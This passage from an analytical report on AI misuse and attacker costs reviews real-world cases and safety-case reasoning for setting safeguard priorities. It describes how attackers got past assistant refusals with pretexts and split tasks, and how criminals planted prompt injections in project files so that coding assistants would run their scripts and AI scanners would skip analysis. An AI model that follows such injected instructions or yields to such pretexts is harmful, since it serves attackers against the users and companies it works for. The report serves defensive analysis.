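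Refusals slowed some attackers. A novice asked for a tool that floods a target with traffic, supposedly to test his home network. The assistant built a basic version and objected only when it became clear that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. He then spent considerable effort trying to get more help. A Spanish-speaking attacker who was targeting cryptocurrency apps argued with one model for a long time, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. He copied the records of more than 1,300 users from at least one app.

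Cisco Talos concludes that the models' safeguards accomplished little. That seems right for the attacker who switched, since he lost only the time he spent arguing with the refusals before he tried a substitute. It may slightly understate the safeguards' effect on the novice, who got a tool but couldn't improve it by himself.

Attacks could also fail even when the assistant cooperated. One Portuguese-speaking operator had an assistant run more than 500 commands over 64 sessions, including a password-guessing program that tried about 1.9 million passwords without getting in. Some of this operator's work may have been legitimate security testing. The researchers found that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved. But Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that a novice had breached 14 companies.

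Two of the cases include enough numbers for a rough cost estimate. A French-speaking attacker used an assistant to turn public research on a known flaw in web software into a program for collecting passwords and access keys. The target list contained 9,180 systems, and the attacker's files held material from 54 of them, or about one in 170. If the program ran for two days on a server that costs $2 per hour (both figures are assumptions), the computing cost $96, or less than $2 per compromised system. A hit rate this low would be a serious problem for an attacker who had to work on every target by hand.

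The other attacker tried blank, default and weak passwords on file-sharing programs, so he didn't need a software flaw. He ended up with a list of 814 accessible copies of one program, most of which still had the default password. He used the computers to mine cryptocurrency, and payment records show that he made money. He had AI assistants on his servers, but the recovered conversations don't connect them to the mining software.

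### Cases from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

Several observed attacks involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate used ten rented machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. A person checking one app per minute would need 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years. The attacker used an ordinary scanning program, so they could have searched this many apps without a language model. AI made more difference in another affiliate's attack, after the initial break-in. This affiliate broke into a software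 provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents then did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

Google's September report describes a similar case, in which an attacker who had broken into a company's cloud account used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign to collect passwords and keys. The operation took less than six hours, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). It yielded thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. CyberInsider reported that Google also found a server where another AI-assisted operation had stored more than 23,800 passwords, keys and other secrets. The techniques weren't new, and Google had not seen attackers use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in real targets without human help.

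*Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) reports that by November attackers were using free software that coordinates several AI agents. The attacker supplies a target and an objective, and the agents look for weaknesses. Attackers still mostly get in through exposed credentials and unpatched bugs. Kidwai also reports that attackers exploited more than 20 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight per month a year earlier. These figures compare one month with an average and don't show that AI found any of the flaws.

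An earlier Anthropic study covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Of these, 67.3% (about 560) had used AI to develop tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This percentage is hard to generalise from because requests for malware are among the easier kinds of misuse to recognise, so they are probably more common among banned accounts than among all attackers.

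### Attackers who want something other than money

The best-documented attacker without a profit motive is a Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a name Microsoft uses for Russian state hackers. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. To reach particular people, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic. It also spent several days taking apart stolen software for a drone's vision system.

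Few criminals could justify that much work on each target, but the group broke in by fairly ordinary methods, relying heavily on stolen credentials and on phishing that abused legitimate sign-in pages. Even an attacker with a state's budget apparently prefers a cheap method when one is available, and reserves lengthy work for choosing victims and studying what it has stolen.

The group also used AI agents to replace detected malware with less effort than defenders had counted on. When a security product recognised the malware, the agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer did. In the work-averse attacker model, attackers move to a new tool sooner when replacing the old one takes less effort. Anthropic says that attackers could "at least in theory" now replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them.

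Anthropic also mentions a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who used stolen API keys to attack several victims. A language model can supply some of the expertise that such attackers often lack. One case doesn't show how many others have discovered this, or whether a violent group with few technical members would benefit as much as someone who already knows how to use stolen keys.

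### How attackers keep their costs down

The same few methods appear in several of these investigations.

| Method | Observed example | Cost that it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Pretexts | False claims of ownership or of a professional role | Time and skill needed to get past refusals |
| Split tasks | A toolkit with more than a dozen specialised agents | Risk that any single request looks malicious |
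| Bulk accounts | Software that registers accounts and pools them | Usage limits and bans |
| Stolen access | A victim's API key, used for about three weeks | Fees and identity checks |
| Switching models | A move to an uncensored model after refusals | Time spent arguing |

Splitting tasks is a problem for any safeguard that judges each request separately. The toolkit in the table, called Hephaestus, also had 15 written procedures for different stages of an attack, and none of its agents was given the whole objective. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted. It also found that the operators had broken into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

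Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the trade in accounts. One group linked to China tried to use a publicly available script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. A second group used software that combines several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so that losing one matters less. These tools make bans a weaker deterrent than they would be if attackers had to register every account by hand. Providers can still make accounts harder to obtain by checking identities.

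Some criminals sell access to jailbroken models, and their buyers pay for somebody else's expertise and accounts instead of doing the work themselves. Xanthorox was advertised to criminals as an independent AI model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial models. Other criminals use open models that don't refuse requests. One such model, WhiteRabbitNeo, is popular with criminals, according to Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*.

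None of these cases shows a gradient-based attack. Prompt logs are better evidence on this point than the finished web pages in the 2022 phishing study, because an attacker who computed a string on a separate machine would still have to paste it into the assistant, where it would look very different from a claim to own a server. However, the logs come from people careless enough to expose their own files, and skilled attackers who are more careful could be using other methods.

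Most of these attackers also seem to have had little reason to use gradient-based attacks, since a single sentence about a bug bounty often worked. The experiments that priced universal jailbreaks used requests that models are supposed to refuse, but attackers in the logs asked for things that security professionals ask for every day, such as a program that tests passwords. For these requests the attacker needs only a believable reason, so a model could do very well in a jailbreak test and still help many criminals.

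Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had not yet achieved a breakthrough against the "core security logic" of frontier models, while Cisco Talos found that safeguards gave little protection. These findings appear to conflict, but they could both be right if attackers succeed by lying about who they are, without breaking that core logic.

### Prompt injection and the OWASP ranking

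The other half of the evidence concerns attacks on AI products, where attention doesn't seem to match recorded harm. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, put prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP acknowledged prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten if it had ranked the risks by incidents alone.

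OWASP's plausible explanation is that companies work hard to prevent injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers make 100,000 attempts, defences stop 99.9% of them, and one success in 20 becomes public. The database would contain five incidents. It would also contain five if attackers made only 100 attempts and all of them succeeded. Readers therefore can't tell from the incident count alone whether attackers rarely try injection or try it often and are usually stopped.

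Counts of blocked attempts and a comparison between companies would help to show whether strong defences explain the low count. If they do, companies with weak defences should suffer many successful injections. If few of those companies report any, either attackers aren't trying very often or the victims aren't noticing. OWASP's ranking comes from practitioners' judgement, so it can reflect what they spend their time on as well as what attackers do.

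Recorded incidents could be scarce for at least two other reasons. Investigators may classify an attack that used injection by its result, such as stolen data or malicious software. Criminals may also have better options, as they did when European shops accepted payment cards without PIN protection. For example, someone who can find a working password in a public code repository doesn't need to use injection to get one from an email assistant.

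Even so, attackers now use injection outside experiments. Anthropic lists it among the methods opportunistic criminals use against deployments of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to different models. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for injection.

A criminal group called TeamPCP has used injection against programmers. According to Mitchell, it hid files in the project folders that coding assistants read, including configuration files meant to make an assistant run the group's scripts. It also put text into malicious code to make AI security scanners fail or skip their analysis. It altered the descriptions of software packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious ones to developers, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are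 using AI*.

These attacks meet conditions that laboratory studies often assume. A coding assistant routinely reads its project's configuration files and often has permission to run commands. The cases show that criminals consider injection worth trying. They don't show how often an assistant followed the injected instructions or how much money the group made from it, so it's unclear from them whether injection belongs at the top of the list.

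### Permissions, packages and stolen keys

The damage from an injected instruction depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only summarise an email might produce a misleading summary, while one that can also send messages and open files could leak a company's records. OWASP calls the general problem "excessive agency", and practitioners moved it from sixth place to third in 2026. Coker reports that OWASP recommends giving agents fewer tools, fewer functions within each tool, and narrower permissions. OWASP also advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get an instruction past the model.

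This advice limits what an attacker can gain from a successful injection. A filter makes such an injection harder to write, but an attacker who writes one can reuse it. If the assistant has no permission to send money, even a perfect injection can't be used to steal any. This is less convenient for the company, because a person has to approve transfers that the assistant could have made alone, but the company doesn't have to predict what the next injection will look like.

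Users of the AI agent OpenClaw give it broad access to their computers. They can also add "skills", small packages that teach the agent new tasks. In early 2026, attackers distributed malicious packages disguised as skills. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that a skill could use OpenClaw's access to run programs and copy files from the user's computer. Once a user installs a malicious skill, the attacker doesn't need to fool the model, because the attacker's code is already on the computer. OpenClaw's marketplace now scans every skill automatically.

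TeamPCP used this approach on a larger scale. In March 2026 it claimed responsibility for compromising several popular software projects, including LiteLLM and the security scanner Trivy. It inserted a program into them that stole cloud keys and other credentials from the computers where developers built their software, then made money from the credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated many break-ins connected to the campaign.

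This attack is unusually scalable in Herley's terms because TeamPCP had to compromise each project only once, and other companies' normal update processes then delivered the malicious code to everyone downstream. The partnerships also gave the group a way to make money from stolen passwords. LiteLLM was a particularly useful target because companies use it to connect to several AI providers, so a single installation may hold keys to all of them.

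An attacker with a stolen AI key can run models at the victim's expense, look through any data the account can reach, or sell the key. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks, broke into a French retail chain, and continued work on a shop for stolen payment cards. Axios reports that some of the attackers in Cisco's logs also appeared to use compromised corporate accounts and keys instead of paying.

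Google found that the average price of stolen AI accounts on criminal marketplaces more than doubled during 2026, according to Mitchell. The increase could mean that more criminals want access, that providers are closing stolen accounts faster, or both. In either case, criminals are paying for commercial models when free alternatives exist, so they evidently think the commercial models are enough of an improvement to justify the price for at least some jobs.

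A stolen corporate account weakens defences that depend on accounts being hard to get, because it has usually passed any identity checks already. The company's normal traffic can also hide the attacker's. A provider might be more hesitant to close the account than it would be with an anonymous free one, because the victim's employees would lose a service they rely on.

Some attackers also steal computing power. In one intrusion, an attacker found an exposed access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and used it to get into a company's cloud account. The attacker then switched on AI services, rented machines in the company's name and asked for a larger quota of graphics chips. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes this as turning stolen cloud access into subsidised AI infrastructure. Threat models that give the attacker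 a fixed compute budget can therefore be wrong, because the victim may be paying for the compute. The company could have limited the damage by giving the token fewer permissions.

Criminals have also stolen AI models. Mitchell reports a healthcare case in which they took drug research and a proprietary model and threatened to release both unless the company paid. The thieves could profit without running the model, because its owner would pay to keep it private. A model can therefore be worth stealing even if it is useless to everyone else, and ordinary extortion gangs could steal one wherever a company protects its models no better than its other files. Discussions of weight theft tend to focus instead on states that want to use a frontier model.

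### Distillation on a company's budget

Distillation takes a lot of money but almost no special access. Google regularly detects coordinated campaigns to copy its models' behaviour, and some have involved more than 100 million prompts, according to Mitchell. The attackers hid the source of the traffic with proxies, stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts.

If each answer contains 1,000 tokens and the provider charges $5 per million tokens, 100 million answers cost $500,000. Most hobbyists could not afford that, but it is small compared with what a company spends developing a competitive model. Spread over 10,000 accounts and 100 days, the campaign would need 100 prompts per account per day, which a busy customer might easily send. The price, answer length and number of accounts are assumptions, and stolen or trial accounts would make the campaign cheaper for the attacker.

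Attackers have sent far more queries than most research on model stealing considers. The largest campaigns against Google used at least 100 million queries, a thousand times the 100,000 that marked the top band in the practitioner survey. A defence that limits queries per account would therefore have to link thousands of accounts to one customer.

In February, Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models by distillation. At that time, it had not seen state-linked hacking groups attack frontier models directly. The observed attackers match the commercial rival in the usual list of attacker types, and they behave roughly as a rival's budget and incentives would predict.

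The United States and China disagree about whether distilling American models is theft. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Using fraudulent accounts for distillation suggests that a customer doubts it is allowed.

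It is less clear how much distillation has helped. Reuters quotes a US official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The number of prompts a distiller sent doesn't show which view is right, because it doesn't measure how much the distiller's model improved.

Google has responded with defences that try to detect distillation and make the copied model worse, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. This resembles Herley's suggestion of making attacks less profitable. A rival that can't tell which of its 100 million answers are good training material has to spend more on checking them, even if the provider doesn't ban its accounts.

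Distillers may choose targets differently from other attackers. Anthropic found that all but one of its cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception, a distillation campaign, involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos class. One possible explanation is that a rival gains most from copying the best model, whereas any competent model can produce a phishing page. Anthropic partly attributes the lack of other cases involving the more powerful class to its stronger safeguards against harmful cyber tasks, and price or availability may also have mattered. One case is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

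### What threat reports miss

A provider sees only its own customers, so better safeguards can make misuse look rarer without reducing it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attackers use a provider's model and the provider catches a third of them, or 200. It then improves its safeguards, which drive 300 attackers to open models, and it catches half of those who remain. The provider now catches 150, a fall of 25%, though there are still 1,000 attackers. (They may be less effective with a weaker model, which would be a real benefit that neither count captures.)

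Investigators sometimes detect attackers using local models. Cisco's researchers learned from leaked logs that an attacker had switched to an uncensored model, and ITPro reports that a China-linked group ran a local model inside cloud accounts it had broken into. But investigators usually detect local use only when an attacker makes a mistake or breaks into someone else's system, so they will miss most people who download a model and use it at home.

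Selection affects the published cases too. Anthropic picked notable and novel ones, which will tend to make attackers look more sophisticated than they usually are. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that attackers, like other users, most often use AI for research and troubleshooting. Routine uses, such as asking a model to explain an error message, are unlikely to become case studies. Cisco's sample tends to make attackers look less sophisticated, since all of them had made a mistake that exposed their files.

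This bias makes the absence of gradient attacks more informative. A provider that caught a criminal using one would probably report it because the case would be unusual. This reasoning doesn't apply to pretexts, which are so ordinary that a provider could see thousands and mention only a few.

The companies supplying this evidence also have a stake in how it is received. Cisco and Google sell security products, and AI providers benefit when governments treat distillation as an attack. Their evidence may still be right, but outsiders usually can't check it. Repeated coverage can also make it look better supported than it is. Mitchell, CyberInsider, SecurityWeek and ITPro all described the six-hour campaign, but all four relied on the same Google report. Their descriptions of the attacker also differ, with SecurityWeek naming TeamPCP and CyberInsider mentioning only a financially motivated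 actor.

The largest gap in the evidence for estimating costs is data on failed attacks. If ten groups each spend $10,000 and only one succeeds, the average cost of a success is $100,000, but someone who reads a report on only the successful group would estimate $10,000. Cisco's logs are valuable partly because they include failed attempts, such as the 1.9 million passwords that didn't work.

### Threats that deserve more attention

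The best-supported claim is that most threat models understate the importance of stolen access. Cisco found signs of it in attackers' logs, Google in marketplaces and break-ins, and Anthropic in its own customers' keys. These kinds of observation have different blind spots. Yet none of the six attacks in the practitioner survey involves a stolen account, and papers that count queries usually assume that the attacker pays for them or gets banned. Researchers could correct this with little extra work by reporting how an attack's cost changes when the attacker charges it to someone else's account.

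There is similarly good evidence of attacks through compromised software packages. Incident responders dealt with the consequences, and the attackers found a way to make money. Much of this is conventional computer security, which may be why it gets less attention from people who study models. A company that spends heavily on jailbreak resistance but lets its coding assistant install any package probably has the wrong spending priorities, unless its model can do something exceptionally dangerous.

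Pretexts and split tasks also look underweighted, though the extent is harder to judge. The evidence that they work comes mainly from Cisco's logs, with some support from Google on pretexts. Jailbreak research includes false roles and invented scenarios, but it usually tests whether one forbidden request gets one harmful answer. That test can't detect an attacker who makes 15 permissible requests in separate sessions. A test for this would have to judge the whole project and also count how many honest security researchers the safeguard turned away.

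It seems fairly well established that very large distillation campaigns exist, but their effect on rivals' models remains uncertain. Researchers have neglected the problem of linking thousands of accounts to one buyer without spying on ordinary customers. Research that assumes a single account with a query limit will be of little help with this problem.

Indirect prompt injection, by contrast, already gets plenty of attention. Criminals have begun to use it, particularly against coding tools, but there is too little public evidence to show that it causes more harm than stolen keys do. Cutting spending on defenses against it for that reason would be risky, because agents are getting more permissions and, if OWASP is right, the number of incidents is low partly because of that spending.

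Attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference leave no obvious trace, so their absence from threat reports is only weak evidence that they are rare. It is easier to judge how common gradient-based jailbreaks are, because the prompts would look strange to anyone who read them. Attackers also have little reason to use these jailbreaks if they can succeed by claiming to own a server.

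## How attacker costs enter safety cases and security priorities

Records of past attacks help a developer see which threats are common. But a developer about to release a more capable model also has to judge attacks that nobody has carried out yet, such as a novice using the model to make a biological weapon. It can set out that judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated setting.

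*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes two ways to argue that the risk of misuse is low. If a model lacks dangerous abilities, the developer can show that, and the effort an attack would take doesn't matter. Once the model has such abilities, the developer has to show that its safeguards keep attackers from using them, which depends on how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards.

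### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write out this kind of argument for an imaginary developer. Their attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000. They count a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer must show that the expected harm from such attempts stays below a set threshold.

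The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps an attacker would need help with. Red-teamers then try to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has got the model to answer after each hour of work. An answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the unprotected model.

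Red-teamers keep their accounts during this test, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. Whenever the system would have banned someone, the developer adds time to that person's total instead. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks to measure how much time to add.

An "uplift model" then turns the time into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The expected harm per year is

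$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates R for a world without its assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

Safeguards affect p(t) by slowing attackers down. If an attacker with an unprotected model makes Q useful requests per unit of time, r requests take r/Q. With safeguards, the same requests take an extra E(r), which comes from the red team's results. So

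$$p_{\text{protected}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

The attacker can still reach the same chance of success, but later, and some attackers give up before then.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Ten people a year attempt an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. Of these, 70% give up after one month, 25% after four months and 5% after 16 months. Their chances of success are:

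| Time spent | No assistant | Unprotected assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 0.2% |
| 4 months | 0.1% | 2% |
| 16 months | 1% | 10% |

An attacker with the unprotected assistant makes one request a day. Suppose the safeguards add three days to each request, so everything takes four times as long. Someone who spends 16 months then gets only as far as an unhindered attacker gets in four, and has a 2% chance of success instead of 10%. The next table shows the result, along with two variations. (For times between those listed above, it assumes that the chance of success rises in a straight line.)

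| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected harm per year | Harm added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.075% | $7.5 million | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 1.14% | $114 million | $106.5 million |
| Three extra days per request | 0.15% | $15 million | $7.5 million |
| One extra day per request | 0.43% | $43 million | $36 million |
| Three months' delay once, then none | 0.45% | $45 million | $37.5 million |

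Adding three days to each request removes 93% of the harm that the unprotected assistant would add. The last row describes a universal jailbreak that takes three months to find and then works on every request. Somebody who gives up after four months makes one month's progress in either case, but somebody who keeps going for 16 months gets 13 months of unhindered help with the universal jailbreak. To estimate the risk, the developer therefore has to know both how long a red-teamer needed to find a jailbreak and whether the next request needs new work.

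Anthropic made a similar argument in its February 2026 risk report. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work across the whole subject without making the answers worse. It concedes that an attacker might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone, and says it is less confident in its safeguards in that case.

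The curves for p(t) are harder to measure than the time lost to safeguards. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Every participant made critical errors. This is decent evidence that the model helps with planning, but experts have to guess how to convert a score on a two-day plan into a probability of completing a months-long project.

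### Premises that depend on attacker cost

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Several of its premises concern what attackers can afford:

- Individual red-teamers are more skilled than individual novices, with comparable resources and good incentives.
- The developer hasn't underestimated how hard it is to replace a banned account.
- A new jailbreak doesn't increase the number of people who attempt an attack.
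- The developer can respond to a new jailbreak before attackers have had time to finish.

The premise about skill seems sound if each novice works alone, since professional red-teamers should be better at jailbreaking. But a novice can also buy a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues address this by letting red-teamers search forums and black markets, and by having the developer buy any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice might pay.

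At the time of the February report, Anthropic's bounty paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is more than a novice with $30,000 could offer. But a seller can make $50,000 by selling the same jailbreak to five novices for $10,000 each. FAR.AI's price estimates don't rule out such a purchase either. Where its search found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI put the cost at more than $14,200, and a novice with $30,000 could afford twice that amount.

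The premise about bans looks weakest. Red-teamers can't legally steal accounts, so Clymer and colleagues leave illegal methods to expert judgement. But stolen keys and corporate accounts are among the best-documented methods of real attackers. Suppose two of the three extra days in the example come from replacing banned accounts. An attacker using a stolen company account that the provider hesitates to close loses only one day per request. If every attacker did this, the harm added by the assistant would rise from $7.5 million to $36 million a year, even though the filters would be no easier to fool.

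Some stolen accounts would be worth even more. According to the February report, Anthropic lets some vetted customers use its models without the filters that block help with weapons. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. An attacker with an exempt customer's key has to get past only the refusals trained into the model. Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously, because it pays outside firms to look for leaked keys on criminal markets, particularly keys from organisations with exemptions.

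The argument also depends on safeguards staying on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an admission in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and many of the vendors that vetted them couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. An attacker hired for one of these jobs wouldn't have needed a jailbreak to get past the filters, and would have been paid for the work. The filters were still off for this traffic when the February report called Anthropic's contribution to catastrophic risk from bioweapons "very low but not negligible".

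This means that thousands of hours of red-teaming against a filter provide no evidence about a route that bypasses it, though it doesn't mean that any contractor misused the access. Developers probably need to use some of their red-team budget to list every way to reach the model, including the ordinary ones.

### Time to respond

Safeguards can also weaken after release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps testing throughout deployment and corrects any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation with example parameters, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working entirely. The risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers still need time to finish their projects, so a one-month response is fast enough.

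The three-month figure depends on the type of harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for attacks that need only a few requests or a few days. Many cyberattacks fit that description. The simulation holds the number of attempts fixed, but a well-publicised jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Doubling the number of attempts would double the expected harm.

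A developer that couldn't fix the weakness would have to restrict access to the model, which would be expensive but conceivable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up. Withdrawing a model that customers already depend on would be harder than delaying a new one.

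### Attackers named in company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) names more capable attackers for more dangerous models. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do.

| Model ability | Attackers | Recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous | Maintain or improve existing filters, access controls, red-teaming and security |
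| Help with new weapons of this kind | Teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Safeguards and security that such teams are unlikely to beat | Protections at least as strong as the existing ones, covering more uses |
| Automated research in sensitive fields | Top-tier states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Similar protection against states, plus strict internal controls | Research on much stronger security, and close monitoring of internal development |

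The last two columns differ because Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to what it recommends for the industry. Naming an attacker in the framework therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic claims it can stop that attacker. The February risk report says that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the protected models' weights, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and anyone with a state's backing from that claim. Anthropic had likewise designed these protections in May 2025 to stop non-state attackers.

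Other companies have assumed similar attackers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold for biology at meaningful help to novices with a basic technical background. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework referred to significant help for a low-resourced actor. These limits differ, because a novice may have the money to hire experts and a low-resourced actor may already have the expertise.

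For attackers who want to steal a model's weights, the research organisation RAND gave more specific limits in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*:

| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with broad security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
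| 4 | 100 people with varied expertise | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's Security Level 4, which Anthropic uses as a rough target in its industry recommendations, is meant to withstand attackers in tier 4. Attackers in the top tiers also have advantages that their budgets don't include, such as a state's existing spying infrastructure and legal protection.

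RAND's tiers show that budget alone is a poor measure of an attacker's ability. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case can have three times as much money as RAND's tier 2 attacker, but would probably be much worse at breaking into a company. An attacker who steals the model's weights can also remove its safeguards, and so doesn't need to spend time evading them. Clymer and colleagues assume that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards, so their argument depends on a separate argument that the weights are secure.

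### A minimum that doesn't require a forecast

Some researchers prefer not to start by estimating how many people will attack and how long they will persist, because both are difficult to estimate. Timm and colleagues propose FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which tests whether a model resists attacks that are already known and cheap. Common jailbreaks from a chosen set, used alone or in combination, should not reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

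They argue that a full safety case needs detailed risk modelling, but that identifying the defences a developer has no excuse for omitting is much easier. Several companies already run the necessary defences in commercial products and have described them publicly. If a cheap automated search can find a weakness, the developer can run the same search and train against the results.

The standard is more informative when a model fails, because failure shows that an attacker with a modest budget and the right tools can bypass its safeguards. In July 2026, two of the four flagship models tested had universal jailbreaks that cost a few hundred dollars to find. The developers of those two models couldn't credibly claim in a safety case that finding a jailbreak would delay a well-equipped attacker by months, at least in the subjects where the jailbreaks worked.

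A pass is weaker evidence, partly because the first version of the test leaves out adaptive attacks. A developer could also train on the listed techniques and pass without becoming much better at resisting others. FAR.AI plans to update the list, which should help, but updates will always lag behind new attacks.

The standard still requires some judgement about attackers, because someone has to decide which attacks count as cheap and readily available. Researchers can run those attacks, so this judgement is easier to check than a guess about how many people want to commit mass murder. The standard seems best as an entry requirement, and a developer that fails it should fix the problem before arguing about the probabilities.

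### Ranking threats by harm prevented

A developer that meets the minimum still has to decide what to spend money on next. One simple way is to estimate how much harm each defence would prevent per dollar:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{attempts per year} \times \text{drop in success} \times \text{loss per success}}{\text{yearly cost of defence}}$$

The drop in success is the amount by which the defence lowers the chance that an attempt works. All the numbers below are invented.

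| Threat | Attempts per year | Drop in success | Loss per success | Cost of defence | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack on a closed model | 0.1 | 0.8 | $1 million | $100,000 | 0.8 |
| Common prompt injection | 200 | 0.05 | $20,000 | $100,000 | 2 |
| Rare mass-casualty misuse | 0.001 | 0.5 | $10 billion | $1 million | 5 |

The injection defence prevents $2 of harm per dollar, compared with 80 cents for the defence against the white-box attack. The injection defence cuts the success rate by only five percentage points, but it applies to 200 attempts a year. The white-box defence looks best in an experiment because it cuts the success rate by 80 points, but hardly anyone attempts that attack.

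The mass-casualty case comes first on these numbers, but its score depends on a frequency that nobody can observe. Changing it tenfold in each direction gives:

| Attempts per year | Priority | Chance of seeing no attempts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 5 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 90% |

The defence could be the worst investment of the three or by far the best, but the most likely observation in every case is ten years without an attempt. A security team that ranked threats by counting incidents would give this one a frequency of zero and spend nothing on it, and even a decade of data would rarely reveal the mistake. By contrast, a company with good logs would soon notice if it was getting 20 injection attempts a year instead of 200.

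The rare case outweighs injection whenever there are more than 0.0004 attempts a year, or one every 2,500 years. A developer only needs to decide whether the true rate is plausibly higher than that, without estimating it precisely. Evidence other than incidents can help, such as how many groups have tried to make similar weapons by other means and which steps stopped them. The uplift model is meant to do roughly this by splitting the risk into attempts, persistence and chances of success.

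The formula treats each defence separately, which is rarely quite right. A filter that blocks weapons questions may also catch some cyber misuse, and the second million dollars spent countering a threat usually achieves less than the first. The formula also assumes that the costs of attacking stay the same and that attackers who fail give up.

### How quickly a price goes out of date

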